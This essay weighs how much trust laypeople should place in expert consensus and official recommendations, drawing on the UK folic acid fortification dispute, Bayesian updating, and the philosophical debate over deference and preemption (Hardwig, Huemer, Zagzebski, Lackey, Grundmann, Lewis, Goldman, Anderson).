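# How Much Weight to Give Expert Consensus on Policy, and When to Check the Evidence Behind It

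## What it means to presume that expert advice is right

To defer to experts is to believe what they say, or do what they advise, because they say it. Everyone does this to some degree. Governments, professional bodies and international agencies issue advice on food, medicines, vaccines, pollution and money, and very few recipients could test any of it. Philosophers disagree about how far such deference should go, and researchers have tried to measure how often established advice turns out to be wrong. Both groups are trying to help outsiders judge roughly how likely advice is to be right before they read any studies, and what should change that estimate.

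The UK government's guidance page *Folic acid*, last updated in July 2026, advises women who are pregnant or trying for a baby to take 400 micrograms of folic acid (synthetic vitamin B9) every day, ideally from three months before conception and at least until the twelfth week of pregnancy. The tablets lower the risk of neural tube defects, which are severe malformations of the brain and spine such as spina bifida. A woman who follows the advice cannot tell from her own case whether it worked, because her pregnancy would almost certainly have been unaffected without the tablets too. Wald (2022), in *Folic acid and neural tube defects*, puts the frequency of these defects at between about 5 and 100 per 10,000, depending on the place.

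She could read the research instead, since the decisive study is public. *Prevention of neural tube defects* (MRC Vitamin Study Research Group, 1991) reports a trial of 1,817 women at 33 centres in seven countries, all of whom had already had an affected pregnancy. They were randomly assigned to folic acid, a mixture of other vitamins, both, or neither. Among the 1,195 pregnancies with a known outcome there were 27 defects, 6 in the women on folic acid and 21 in the rest, a reduction of 72%. But these women were at unusually high risk, and they took 4 milligrams a day, ten times what the government recommends to her. To apply the result to her own tablet, she also has to infer how the effect shrinks with the dose. Wald, who led the trial, has published an equation for this. For a woman whose blood folate starts at a level common in many populations, it gives a reduction of about 82% at 4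 milligrams and only about 36% at 0.4. Wald thinks health authorities should recommend the higher dose to every woman who could become pregnant.

A little checking has taken her from a plain instruction to a disagreement among specialists. To understand that disagreement, she needs to distinguish an expert consensus from an official recommendation. An expert consensus is a view shared by the great majority of people with demonstrated competence on a question, such as the view that folic acid prevents many neural tube defects. An official recommendation is advice on what to do from a body with public standing, and it may not match the consensus.

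The UK dispute over folic acid in flour shows the gap between them. Everyone involved accepts that folic acid works, but they disagree about the dose. From 13 December 2026 (the date given by Campden BRI, a food research organisation), UK millers will have to add 0.25 milligrams of folic acid per 100 grams of non-wholemeal wheat flour. The government expects this to prevent about a fifth of neural tube defects. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the case for 'fully effective folic acid fortification'*, a collection of statements for journalists, the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists asked for 1 milligram, which it expects to prevent about four-fifths. In the same collection, Robin May, chief scientific adviser of the Food Standards Agency, said two government committees had reached a clear consensus that the lower level is appropriate.

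### The parts of a recommendation

People who agree about what the vitamin does can still disagree about whether to add it to flour, because a recommendation combines a factual claim about what a measure does with a value judgement about which outcomes matter and a judgement about what is practical.

Part of the flour dispute is factual. Officials chose the level of folic acid so that no more people than now would consume over 1 milligram a day, the limit that the US Institute of Medicine set in 1998. The Institute feared that high doses worsen nerve damage in people who lack vitamin B12, because it had found more than a hundred cases of worsening among patients on 5 milligrams or more and only eight among those on less. Wald points out that it never divided by the number of patients. The rates were 147 of 279 on the high doses (53%) and 8 of 12 on the low ones (67%). By Wald's account, the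 UK's Committee on Toxicity accepted in 2019 that the analysis was flawed but kept the limit because folic acid can correct the anaemia of B12 deficiency and so delay its diagnosis. Wald sees no evidence that this happens in modern practice. People who know the field are the right ones to settle that argument, and better data could allow them to.

Data could not settle the objections that Wald calls philosophical. Fortification takes away some consumer choice, smacks of the "nanny state", and gives extra folic acid to men, who might gain nothing directly. Wald dismisses all three, partly because governments already tolerate large amounts of harmful salt in processed food. That may well be a good reply, but leading the trial gives Wald great authority on how folic acid affects a pregnancy and no special authority on how much choice shoppers should have. The government responded differently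 to the objection about choice, by exempting wholemeal and gluten-free flours.

Some of the questions are practical, and millers and inspectors probably know more about some of them than any physician. The health department wanted one fixed level instead of a range so that inspectors could check compliance. Relying on tablets alone also has a practical problem. In a survey of nearly half a million women in England that Wald cites, only about one in three had taken folic acid before pregnancy.

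Panels that write guidelines have a formal version of this division. *The GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) framework* (Moberg, Oxman and colleagues, 2018) describes a form on which a public health panel grades the certainty of the evidence and records its judgements about the size of the benefits and harms, cost, fairness, acceptability, feasibility and how much people value the outcomes. A trial can provide evidence on the benefits and harms but has little bearing on fairness.

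The difference matters most where the evidence is thin and the stakes are high. Alonso-Coello, Schünemann and colleagues (2016), in *GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) frameworks*, discuss the case of bedaquiline, then a new drug for tuberculosis that resists the standard medicines. It helped to clear the bacteria, but there were also about 10 more deaths per 100 patients among those who took it (with an uncertainty range of 0 to 89). The expert panel members all had the same summary of the data but could not agree on whether the benefits outweighed the harms, so they voted. Ten thought the benefits were greater, four thought the harms were, and two abstained. Some of that split may come from reading poor data differently, but some is surely about how much extra risk of death a better chance of cure is worth, and a lung specialist has no more authority than the patient on that question.

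*Deference to Experts*, Worsnip's survey of the philosophical literature, gives the example of an economist who knows which policy would raise national income most. That knowledge does not make the economist an authority on whether policy should aim to raise national income rather than equality.

It is hard to tell from outside whether a disagreement is about facts or values, because people tend to argue about values as if they were arguing about facts. *Expert Disagreement* (Sandman, 2017), by a consultant who advised organisations on risk, gives a way to test this. In 1989 the US Environmental Protection Agency and a campaign group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, fought over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. The agency's estimate of the health risk was lower by a factor of ten or more. Sandman asked a spokesperson on each side whether their organisation would change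 its policy if the other side's number proved correct, and both said no. They disagreed about the number, but their underlying disagreement was about how bad a risk has to be before it counts as an emergency.

The presumption that experts are right is strongest for the factual part of their advice, so an outsider who asks whether they are right should first decide which part the question is about.

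### Who counts as an expert

Worsnip distinguishes two conceptions of an expert. On the status conception, an expert is anyone the public treats as a privileged authority on a subject, such as a professor, committee member or official adviser. On the reliability conception, an expert is someone whose public statements on the subject have a good record of being true.

The rule "defer to experts" runs into trouble whether "expert" means someone with status or someone who is reliable. Status is easy to check, since a few minutes online will usually show who holds which post. But people with status can be misinformed, biased by ideology or funding, or dishonest, so status alone is not enough reason to believe them. Reliability is enough, nearly by definition, but it is hard to detect. To know that someone has usually been right, an outsider needs some independent way of knowing the right answers,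 and anyone who has that is already most of the way to being an expert. Worsnip's dilemma is that the rule is bad advice on the status reading, at least if applied across the board, and very hard to follow on the reliability reading.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic and argues that laypeople can identify trustworthy scientists quite easily. Worsnip replies that her criteria mostly track status, so they will not persuade someone who thinks the institutions that confer status are biased. As a compromise, Worsnip suggests treating people as experts when they have the public standing of experts and there is no strong positive reason to think them unreliable.

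People can sometimes check expert advice without technical training by seeing whether a prediction came true. Chile began adding folic acid to wheat flour in 2000, and according to Wald the risk of neural tube defects fell by 43%, as earlier research had predicted. A correct prediction is about as good a sign of reliability as an outsider can get, but most outsiders would learn of this one from Wald, who is a party to the dispute.

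### Primary evidence and systematic reviews

A reader can check the evidence behind a recommendation at several depths. Primary evidence means the original studies, data and records the advice rests on. The 1991 trial is primary evidence for the folic acid tablet. In a systematic review, researchers use a stated method to search for all the studies on a question, and they often pool the results into one estimate. In the guidelines Alonso-Coello and colleagues have in mind, a reader starts at the recommendation and can follow links down to a short summary of the research, then to a table of findings, then to the systematic review.

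Relying on a single study is riskier than relying on a good review, as the history of folic acid shows. In 1981 researchers in Cardiff reported a randomised trial of only 111 women, in which two women on folic acid and four on placebo had pregnancies affected by neural tube defects. Two years later another group found fewer defects among women who had taken a multivitamin, but those women also tended to be better off, and better-off women had a lower risk anyway. Someone who read only the Cardiff trial might have concluded that nobody knew whether the vitamin worked, while someone who read only the multivitamin study might have been convinced too soon. A good review compares such studies and explains their faults.

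Experts rely on summaries as well. Sandman observes that most people the public regards as experts on a question have done none of the important research on it and may not have read it. A family doctor, for example, typically knows only what specialists have concluded about vaccine safety. This works well for settled questions, but on open ones a secondhand expert can mistake the local school of thought for a consensus. Sandman's example was electronic cigarettes, which in 2017 most American specialists considered roughly as dangerous as ordinary ones and most British specialists considered much safer. Many doctors in the United States did not realise the question was open.

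### The presumption as a number

In the language of probability, a presumption is a prior: the probability that someone gives to a claim before weighing the particular evidence at hand. The arithmetic is easiest in odds. To get the odds on a claim, divide the probability that it is true by the probability that it is false, so that a confidence of 95% becomes 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, then takes this form:

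posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the odds after taking the evidence into account. DanielLC, AstraSequi and Ruby note in a LessWrong entry on odds that using odds removes the need to work out how probable the evidence was overall. You only have to work out how much likelier it was under one hypothesis than under the other.

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Updating* (2022) show how strongly a prior can affect a conclusion. In their example, 0.5% of people have a condition, and a test comes back positive for 99% of those who have it and 2% of those who do not. A positive result is therefore about 50 times as likely in someone with the condition as in someone without it. But the prior odds of having the condition were only 1 to 199, and multiplying them by 50 gives roughly 1 to 4, so a person who tests positive still probably does not have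 it, even though the test is very good.

Expert advice is the reverse case, where the prior starts high. Suppose someone is 95% confident that a piece of advice is factually right, then meets evidence that is five times as likely if the advice is wrong as if it is right. The likelihood ratio is one fifth, so the odds that the advice is right fall from 19:1 to 3.8:1, and confidence drops to about 79%. If the evidence is instead twenty times as likely if the advice is wrong, the odds fall to 0.95:1 and confidence to about 49%. The table gives the results for some other starting points.

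| Confidence before | Evidence 2 times likelier if the advice is wrong | 5 times | 20 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 67% | 44% | 17% | 4% |
| 95% | 90% | 79% | 49% | 16% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 83% | 50% |

A strong prior is one that only strong evidence can overturn. If no evidence could change someone's confidence, that confidence isn't a prior. Someone who gives up 95% confidence over one conflicting study was never really that confident.

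The multiplication is easy, and nearly all the difficulty is in judging the likelihood ratio. Suppose somebody cites the Cardiff trial as a reason to doubt folic acid because it showed no clear benefit. A trial that small would often show no clear benefit even if the vitamin worked well, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it should hardly change anyone's confidence. Much the same is true of a dissenting professor, because a determined search will find one on almost any question, whether the consensus is right or wrong. Two independent pieces of evidence, each five times likelier if the advice is wrong, have a combined likelihood ratio of 25 and would lower 95% confidence to 43%, but two newspaper reports of one study count as only one piece of evidence.

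### Believing, acting and looking further

The probability that expert advice is right determines how confident to be in it, but is not enough on its own to decide what to do or whether to read the studies. People who argue about "trusting the experts" often confuse these three questions.

Bennett (2022), in *Judging Expert Trustworthiness*, distinguishes epistemic trust, which is believing what an expert says, from recommendation trust, which is trusting the expert's advice about what to do. In a case Bennett adapts from the medical literature, a 43-year-old woman with breast cancer is recently divorced and newly back at work to support herself. Her doctor explains her treatment options and recommends one that includes chemotherapy, with months of harsh side effects. She can accept every fact the doctor gives her and still reasonably doubt the recommendation if she suspects that the doctor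 has not grasped how much the job matters to her. To earn recommendation trust, the doctor need not share her values but must understand them and advise accordingly.

Whether to act on expert advice also depends on the consequences of a mistake. Folic acid tablets are cheap, and the 1991 trial found no demonstrable harm, though it had limited power to detect rare harms. Suppose a woman would keep taking them as long as there was at least a 10% chance that they helped (odds of 1 to 9). If she starts at odds of 19 to 1 that they help, it would make sense to stop only after seeing evidence 171 times as likely if they don't help as if they do. Now suppose a patient with a reasonable alternative would accept a drug like bedaquiline only with 90% confidence that it does more good than harm (odds of 9 to 1). Starting from the same 19 to 1, the patient would have reason to turn it down after seeing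 evidence little more than twice as likely if the advice is wrong as if it is right.

Looking into the studies is worthwhile when a person might plausibly find something that would change what they do, and when they can read the studies without being misled. The woman with the tablets has little reason to check whether she should take them, and more reason to ask her doctor about the dose. The tuberculosis patient has good reason to ask about everything.

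Writers fall into roughly four camps over how strong the presumption should be. The first, which includes Lewis (2017) in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, would let the experts' view settle an outsider's beliefs almost entirely. Some philosophers go as far as preemption, the view that the expert's judgement replaces the outsider's own reasons. Anderson and others make deference the default but ask outsiders to look for warning signs, such as conflicts of interest or a refusal to answer objections. A more sceptical group thinks outsiders can predict where institutions will fail by studying the incentives of the people inside them, and should withhold trust there. Finally, many in evidence-based medicine hold that advice deserves only as much confidence as the studies behind it can support, whoever issues it.

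## The case for deferring almost always

People who think outsiders should almost always defer to experts tend to start from how little any one person can check. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He can imagine getting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, because "intellect is too small and life too short".

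Hardwig argues that it can be rational to believe a claim without having the evidence for it. A layperson has good reason to believe a claim if she has good reason to think that someone else has good reason to believe it, even if she has not done the research and could not do it, judge it or understand it. Hardwig says he struggled unsuccessfully with first-year calculus and may never be able to follow the evidence for relativity, but he thinks it is rational for him to accept the theory. If beliefs like this were irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more, which Hardwig considers absurd.

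Hardwig concludes from this that rationality "sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". A patient whose doctors disagree should not make his own diagnosis, even after reading up on the illness. He can ask other doctors which specialist is best, but then he is relying on those doctors. Hardwig adds that experts rely on one another in much the same way. A layperson may even think of a devastating objection to an expert's view, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether it is devastating.

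All this makes a strong case that everyone has to defer about most things. The case is weaker for someone who spends months on a single question, since Hardwig accepts that a talented person can become independent of some experts. Huemer (2005) discusses that person more directly in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*

### Why studying the question may not help

Huemer compares three strategies for an ordinary person who wants the truth about a public controversy. Credulity means finding out what most experts think and believing it. Skepticism means giving up on the question at once. Critical Thinking means gathering and judging the arguments and evidence from all sides, giving an expert's opinion no weight beyond the reasons the expert offers.

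Huemer thinks choosing between the experts' judgement and your own is like choosing between two instruments for detecting some property, one right 80% of the time and the other 60%. If you could use only one, you would pick the first, even if the second were your own eyes.

When experts agree, a critical thinker who comes to the same conclusion has gained nothing over simply deferring to them. If she disagrees, she is probably wrong, and if she can't decide, she has probably missed a true belief. When experts are split, she may fail to decide, which leaves her where suspending judgment would have. If she instead reaches a firm view, she has little reason to trust it, because people with more knowledge and more time have not managed to settle the question.

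For the pregnant woman with the folic acid tablets, this means believing that the vitamin prevents neural tube defects and having no opinion on whether 0.4 milligrams is enough. Having no opinion on the dose doesn't help her much, because she still has to take some dose or none, and she would probably follow the official recommendation or ask her doctor.

Huemer also poses a puzzle for people who teach critical thinking. In it, a sincere student who has passed the course says he has studied moral statements thoroughly and concluded that they are neither true nor false. Hardly anyone would adopt that theory on his word. But if his method is too unreliable for his teacher to trust the result, it is hard to see why he should trust it himself.

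Few people are critical thinkers in Huemer's sense, since most who study a question also give some weight to what the experts think. Huemer responds to this compromise by arguing that an ordinary person's impression deserves less weight than a typical expert's, so it should hardly change her conclusion once she has counted all the experts. People also tend to overrate their own impressions, so including them risks a large error for a tiny gain. This argument depends on how strong that tendency is, which Huemer does not measure, because an impression given the right small weight would do no harm.

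He allows exceptions. People have to think for themselves about a personal decision that no expert has discussed. They may also do better than the experts if the experts are biased or have not seriously tried to weigh the arguments, but they need reason to think they are less prone to these faults.

### Preemption and the track-record argument

The preemption view gives the outsider's own reasons no weight. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Zagzebski developed this view by extending Joseph Raz's account of political authority to beliefs. When an authority believes a claim p, that belief is a reason that, in Zagzebski's words, "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p". This applies if the layperson judges, as conscientiously as she can, that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out herself.

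Someone who defers still has her other reasons in mind. Zagzebski compares them to a driver's reasons at a red light. A driver who accepts the law's authority may be in a hurry and worried about a fine, but stops without weighing one against the other.

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, a critic of the view, calls its main support the Track Record Argument. Raz's version goes roughly like this:

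1. On some range of questions, an authority makes fewer mistakes than a layperson does.
2. Suppose the layperson first forms her own opinion and then adds some extra weight to the authority's answer.
3. Sometimes the extra weight brings her round. On those questions her error rate falls to the authority's.
4. Sometimes it isn't enough and she keeps her own answer. On those questions she goes on making mistakes at her old, higher rate.
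5. So she can match the authority's record only by adopting its answer every time.

Step 4 is open to doubt because she declines to defer on the questions where she feels surest, and she may be right more often on those than she usually is. Whether the argument works depends on how much more often she is right on them.

Suppose experts are right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions. A layperson overrides them only on the ten where she feels surest that they are wrong, and she is right on four of those. Picking ten questions at random would have caught about one expert error, so her judgment is much better than chance. But on the other six questions she replaced a right answer with a wrong one, so she scores 88, when she would have scored 90 by always following the experts.

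Each correct override gains a point and each mistaken one loses a point, so overriding pays only if she is right more than half the time on the cases she selects. (If a question has more than two possible answers, she has to be right more often than the experts are on the same cases.)

This is a high bar. The odds that the experts are wrong on a random question are 1 to 9, so her feeling of certainty needs a likelihood ratio above 9 for her to do better by objecting. She felt certain on 4 of the 10 questions they got wrong and 6 of the 90 they got right, so the feeling was six times as common when they were wrong, which is a likelihood ratio of 6. Against experts who are right 99 times in 100, she would need a ratio above 99. If the experts were right only 70 times in 100, a ratio above about 2.3 would be enough, and objecting when she felt certain would improve on their record.

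Lackey objects that it is easy to find better policies than constant deference, such as following the authority except when you know it is wrong, or except when what it says is highly doubtful. The first policy would improve on constant deference, but nobody can follow it as stated, because it is hard to tell whether you know an authority is wrong or only feel sure that it is. The second would beat constant deference only if the layperson's doubts are right more than half the time.

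Grundmann (2021), in *Facing Epistemic Authorities*, doubts that laypeople can reliably judge when not to defer. He cites the psychologist David Dunning's finding that people feel confident in a judgement when they can give reasons for it, when it comes easily, and when it fits what they already believe. In someone who knows little about a subject, none of these is a good sign of being right. The reasons may be the wrong ones, the ease may come from repetition, and the background beliefs may be false. Grundmann admits that whether laypeople could benefit from Lackey's policies is an empirical question, but says there is so far no reason to think they could. At the least, anyone who proposes an exception to deference has to show that such exceptions usually succeed.

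### Whether one's own opinion should count for nothing

Even if a layperson should always side with the experts, it doesn't follow that she should ignore her own reasons. Lackey makes this point about an experiment that Zagzebski uses, in which subjects predict whether a light will flash green or red. It flashes green 75% of the time. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green about 75% of the time, which would make them right on only about 62.5% of flashes. Zagzebski concludes that we should follow the better source every time. Lackey replies that people would do as well as the rats if they kept all their other reasons but treated the better source as always outweighing them.

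Grundmann thinks this is ad hoc, because a source should get weight in proportion to how trustworthy it is, and a source weighted that way won't always win. In his example, an authority is 55% confident of a claim and a layperson is 10% confident. The layperson considers the authority twice as trustworthy as herself, so she gives its figure a weight of two-thirds and her own a weight of one-third. Her weighted average is 40%, so she concludes that the claim is probably false, while the authority thinks it is probably true.

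But this authority is barely confident and only twice as reliable as the layperson. If a body of experts is 95% confident and its view deserves 99 times the weight of hers, the weighted average is about 94%. She would then do much the same whether she let the experts' view replace her own reasons or weighed the two together.

The layperson with 88 points is also a problem for preemption. On the ten questions where she felt sure the experts were wrong, they were right six times. On the other 90 they were right 84 times, or 93%. If she knows this, she should still side with them on all 100 questions, but with 60% confidence on the ten and 93% on the rest. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 if the experts were right, 0 if not) and add up the squares, so that lower is better. She would score 9 if she were 90% confident in the experts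 throughout, and 8 if she adjusted her confidence this way. Her doubts therefore contained information, though not enough to justify overriding the experts. To use it, she has to know how often such doubts have been right in the past, and few people keep that record.

Grundmann has a second argument for preemption that doesn't depend on scores. Suppose Bryan, who is brilliant at mental arithmetic, is asked for 175,998 plus 22,453 and answers 198,451 within seconds. You then do the sum in your head. If you get the same answer, your calculation has changed nothing. If you get a different one, you have almost certainly made a mistake. Either way, your own result is of no use. Philosophers call evidence like Bryan's answer an undercutting defeater, meaning that it makes other evidence unusable without pointing the opposite way. Similarly, if you learn that a red lamp is shining on some objects,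 their looking red is no longer a reason to think they are red, though they still might be.

Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, sets three conditions on this argument. The layperson must have no reason to think that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert's judgement rests on matters outside the expert's field, or that the same evidence could rationally support different answers. These conditions also help explain how the layperson's doubts could be informative. If she tends to be more certain when the experts are wrong, either she has noticed something they missed or they have weighed the shared evidence badly. Someone with less training who has read only the studies the experts have read will seldom have reason to think either is true.

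In *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking* (2026), Grundmann develops a full theory of how expert testimony makes a layperson's own reasoning unusable. He addresses the ten most common challenges to this view, known as preemption, and maintains that laypeople can still subject expert authority to rational scrutiny.

### Lewis's symmetry argument

In *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Gregory Lewis reaches nearly the same advice from a case in which nobody is an expert. Adam and Beatrice are equally good judges of trees and have shared everything they noticed about one tree. Adam is 80% confident that it is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% confident. Oliver hears both figures and knows nothing else about the tree. He has no reason to favour either of them, so his best estimate is 60%. Over 10,000 such disagreements, splitting the difference would give him a smaller average error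 than leaning towards either of them.

Adam knows, as Oliver does, that he and Beatrice are equally reliable. His opinion is no more likely to be right just because it's his own, so he and Beatrice should both move to 60% too.

Adam may object that he has seen the leaves and Oliver hasn't. Lewis replies that Adam's 80% already takes the leaves into account. If Adam averages the two figures and then raises the result because the leaf shape still looks convincing to him, he counts his own view twice.

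The argument depends heavily on the two being equals. If Adam learned that Beatrice was colour-blind, he would have a reason, independent of their dispute, to favour his own estimate. Without such a reason, he is as likely as she is to be missing something.

Adding more people strengthens the case for averaging, because independent errors tend to cancel. The average of ten independent guesses with no shared bias has about a third the error of a typical single guess, and the average of a hundred has about a tenth. Experts also know more than a layperson does. Lewis compares the layperson's brain to a sundial and the experts' to an atomic clock. Once you have read the atomic clock, a glance at the sundial adds practically nothing. Lewis therefore recommends finding the group best placed to answer the question, adopting its view if its members agree, and having little confidence in any answer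 if they are divided.

Lewis's modesty differs slightly from preemption, since a person's own opinion still counts, but only as one vote among equals. Lewis advises people who think they have found something the experts haven't seen to estimate what the experts would conclude once they saw it, and then show it to them. If the experts change their minds, the evidence was as strong as it looked, and if they don't, it probably wasn't. In a footnote, Lewis suggests that a dissenter and a sceptic could bet on the outcome by paying an expert to read the argument, with the loser covering the fee. This is one of the few tests of an outsider's idea that doesn't depend on the outsider's own judgement of it.

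When people average their opinions with others' and report only the result, some opinions can be counted more than once. Suppose Beatrice moves from 40% to 60% after hearing Adam's 80%, and Adam stays at 80%. Charlie's own estimate is 40%, and he averages it with the 80% and 60% he hears from the others to get 60%. The average of the three original estimates is only about 53%. Charlie's result is higher because he counted part of Adam's view twice, once directly and once through Beatrice. In a larger group, this could produce a consensus that few members would have reached alone.

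Lewis's solution is for each person to keep two estimates of how likely a claim is. "Credence by my lights" is based on their own reading of the evidence, and "credence all things considered" also takes everyone else's views into account. Beatrice's estimates are 40% and 60%. She should usually report the first, because it helps other people form an average, and base her own conclusions on the second. So an economist can argue for an unpopular theory for years and still think the government should follow the majority of the profession.

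Choosing the right experts can be hard, as Lewis admits. In the early 1940s, explosives specialists would probably have said that a bomb vastly more powerful than any existing one was not coming, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said that it was. To know which group to follow, an outsider had to recognize that the question was about physics, which required thinking about the subject itself.

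### Outrageous claims

Lackey's main objection to preemption concerns experts who say something absurd. A doctor might tell a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life, or a trusted pastor might tell a congregant that women are morally inferior to men. If the expert's word has replaced all the listener's other reasons, she seems to have no grounds left for rejecting it.

Zagzebski replies that a patient who trusts her own belief about the pills more than she trusts the doctor can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey answers that the patient can reach this point only by weighing the doctor's advice against everything else she knows, which preemption forbids. Grundmann agrees that Zagzebski's reply fails, because reasons with no weight can't overturn whatever took their weight away, just as seeing more red can't show that the red lamp is off.

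Grundmann himself replies that expert testimony removes only the layperson's reasons within the expert's field. She can still use logic, her knowledge of other subjects, and social evidence about what other experts think. If a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour, she can reason that this doctor must be almost alone, because she would have heard of such prescriptions if doctors ever gave them. If a physicist's book contradicts itself, she can reject the contradiction without knowing any physics.

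This reply also applies to an expert whose opinion is dangerous but doesn't sound absurd. Peter Duesberg, a well-known molecular biologist, denied that HIV causes AIDS. According to Grundmann, Duesberg's influence on the South African government delayed antiretroviral drugs and led to hundreds of thousands of avoidable deaths. A layperson did not need to understand virology to know that Duesberg had published in leading journals and that his colleagues had considered and rejected his arguments.

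Grundmann also argues that when an expert's claim sounds absurd, that is only weak evidence that it is wrong. In the Monty Hall problem, for example, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens a different door with no car behind it and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Most people think switching makes no difference, and in the studies Grundmann cites about 85% don't switch. But switching doubles the chance of winning, from one-third to two-thirds, because the first pick is wrong two times in three, and whenever it is wrong, the car is behind the remaining door.

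Grundmann considers eight outrageous claims by experts and finds reasons outside the expert's field to reject six. He accepts that it could be rational to believe the other two, made by the doctor and the pastor, if they live in isolated communities where nobody can find out what other experts think. He makes a similar concession about the Soviet Union under Stalin, where biologists had to endorse Trofim Lysenko's rejection of genetics. A layperson who deferred to official science would have been misled, but Grundmann doubts that many could have recognized the error by their own reasoning.

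Grundmann's reply succeeds for someone who can easily find out what the rest of a profession thinks, as people reading public health advice in an open society usually can. It fails where somebody controls what the experts can say or what the public can hear. The reply also makes preemption milder than it first sounds, since the layperson may still examine an expert's credentials, possible bribery or bias, and standing among colleagues. The boundary between reasons inside and outside a field is also blurred, since the fact that nobody takes 4,000 pills an hour is about both what doctors prescribe and medicine itself.

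### Whether the view defeats itself

If outsiders should believe what the experts believe, that presumably includes what experts believe about how to form beliefs. Most of those experts do not recommend near-total deference. Huemer says most philosophers appear to endorse critical thinking over Credulity, and Lewis says only a minority of epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge and belief) accept views like his. So a person who defers to experts on this question should reject near-total deference.

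Huemer answers that he is writing for professional philosophers, who have to judge arguments on their merits because their opinions make up the consensus. If he persuades them, they can pass the conclusion on to laypeople. This explains how he can argue for the view without contradicting himself, but by his own rule, a layperson who reads the paper before philosophers are persuaded should not yet believe its conclusion.

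Lewis replies that epistemologists who reject modesty may be defending a person's right to stick to her view, and might not claim that doing so makes her more accurate. He adds that many theories run into trouble when applied to themselves, including theories about how to act when unsure which moral theory is correct. He therefore exempts modesty from its own rule, and admits that this is inelegant. The exemption is also arbitrary unless there is some independent reason for it.

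The track-record argument gives outsiders a reason to defer only where there is some ground for thinking the experts are right more often than outsiders are. Obstetricians can check their advice by counting births with and without neural tube defects. Epistemologists have no comparable record on how much weight to give to disagreement, so the argument gives no reason to defer to them about it. The objection therefore succeeds against a rule of deferring to every group of specialists on every subject, but not against a rule limited to subjects where the experts have demonstrably been reliable. The limited rule supports deferring on most of the factual claims behind public health advice, but gives much less support to deference in subjects where nobody has checked the experts' record.

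### What happens if everyone defers

If nobody questioned the experts, their mistakes might last much longer. If nobody learned to reason about a subject, there would eventually be no experts in it, which Grundmann calls a community's "cognitive suicide". Lewis says people who always defer are like investors in index funds, who rely on other investors to work out what each company is worth.

Huemer responds that the long-run benefit to the community has no bearing on what it is rational to believe, because a practice can have that benefit and still give the person who engages in it less accurate beliefs today. He is right, but his point doesn't solve the practical problem.

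Grundmann and Lewis try to solve it by separating investigating from believing. In Grundmann's example, an amateur mathematician believes a theorem because the experts do, and also tries to prove it. When such attempts regularly reach the experts' results, the amateur is becoming an expert. Grundmann adds that working scientists should not treat more eminent colleagues as preemptive authorities, because each scientist may have evidence the others have not considered. In Lewis's version, a researcher can spend a career on a theory that seems right by her own reasoning while thinking that, all things considered, it is probably wrong. Each such researcher will probably fail, but if a community has many of them, there is a good chance that one will find the error.

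Dellsén gives a reason to think for oneself even without expecting to be right. Experts' agreement is better evidence when they judge a question independently than when they copy one another, and this benefits laypeople who rely on it. The reason is strongest for experts, since an outsider's private opinion usually has no effect on the consensus.

So the worry about free-riding doesn't refute the case for deferring in what one believes, but it is a good reason for some people to check the evidence, even when they expect the experts to be right, and to publish what they find. An outsider who finds a mistake in the folic acid trials should report it to people who can judge it, but she doesn't necessarily need to change the tablets she takes first.

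The remaining difficulty is psychological. Lewis suspects that many people could not bear to spend their lives on an idea they thought was probably a dead end, and that groundbreaking researchers may have to be overconfident to do their best work. If so, he thinks the people around them should try to limit the harm from that overconfidence and not celebrate it.

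## The case for deferring by default and checking for warning signs

Even Grundmann, who gives laypeople's own views of the science no weight, lets them look into an expert's credentials, possible biases and standing among colleagues. Other writers make these checks the layperson's main task. They think agreement among experts deserves a strong prior only under certain conditions, and that outsiders can check those conditions without judging the science.

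Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, compares the layperson to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror didn't see the crime, but can still find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman identifies five sources of similar evidence about scientists and doctors: the arguments they give, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials and ratings, their interests and biases, and their past record.

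Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, turns the idea into a checklist for someone with a high-school education and web access. The layperson asks whether the people making a claim have relevant expertise, whether they are honest, and whether they answer objections from others who know the subject, and then whether those who pass agree with one another.

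### Checking individual experts

Credentials are the easiest thing to check. Anderson ranks people in eight steps, from laypeople through scientists in other fields to the leaders of the relevant field, and gives much more weight to those who regularly publish research in it. The ranking is good at exposing inflated lists of dissenters. The Oregon Petition, which rejects the theory that humans are warming the climate, claimed 31,072 signers in 2008, but only 3,697 of them said they had a degree in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences. When *Scientific American* randomly sampled 30 signers who claimed doctorates in climate science, it found one active researcher.

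A credential shows that the people who already run a field think someone has mastered it, so it is only as trustworthy as the field. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had plenty of credentials but doubtful expertise. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, says experts who judge under uncertainty do little better than novices, or even chance, and are prone to much the same biases. That is a serious problem for a forecaster who relies on a hunch, but less so for an obstetrician who relies on a large randomised trial, because the trial's design controls much of the bias.

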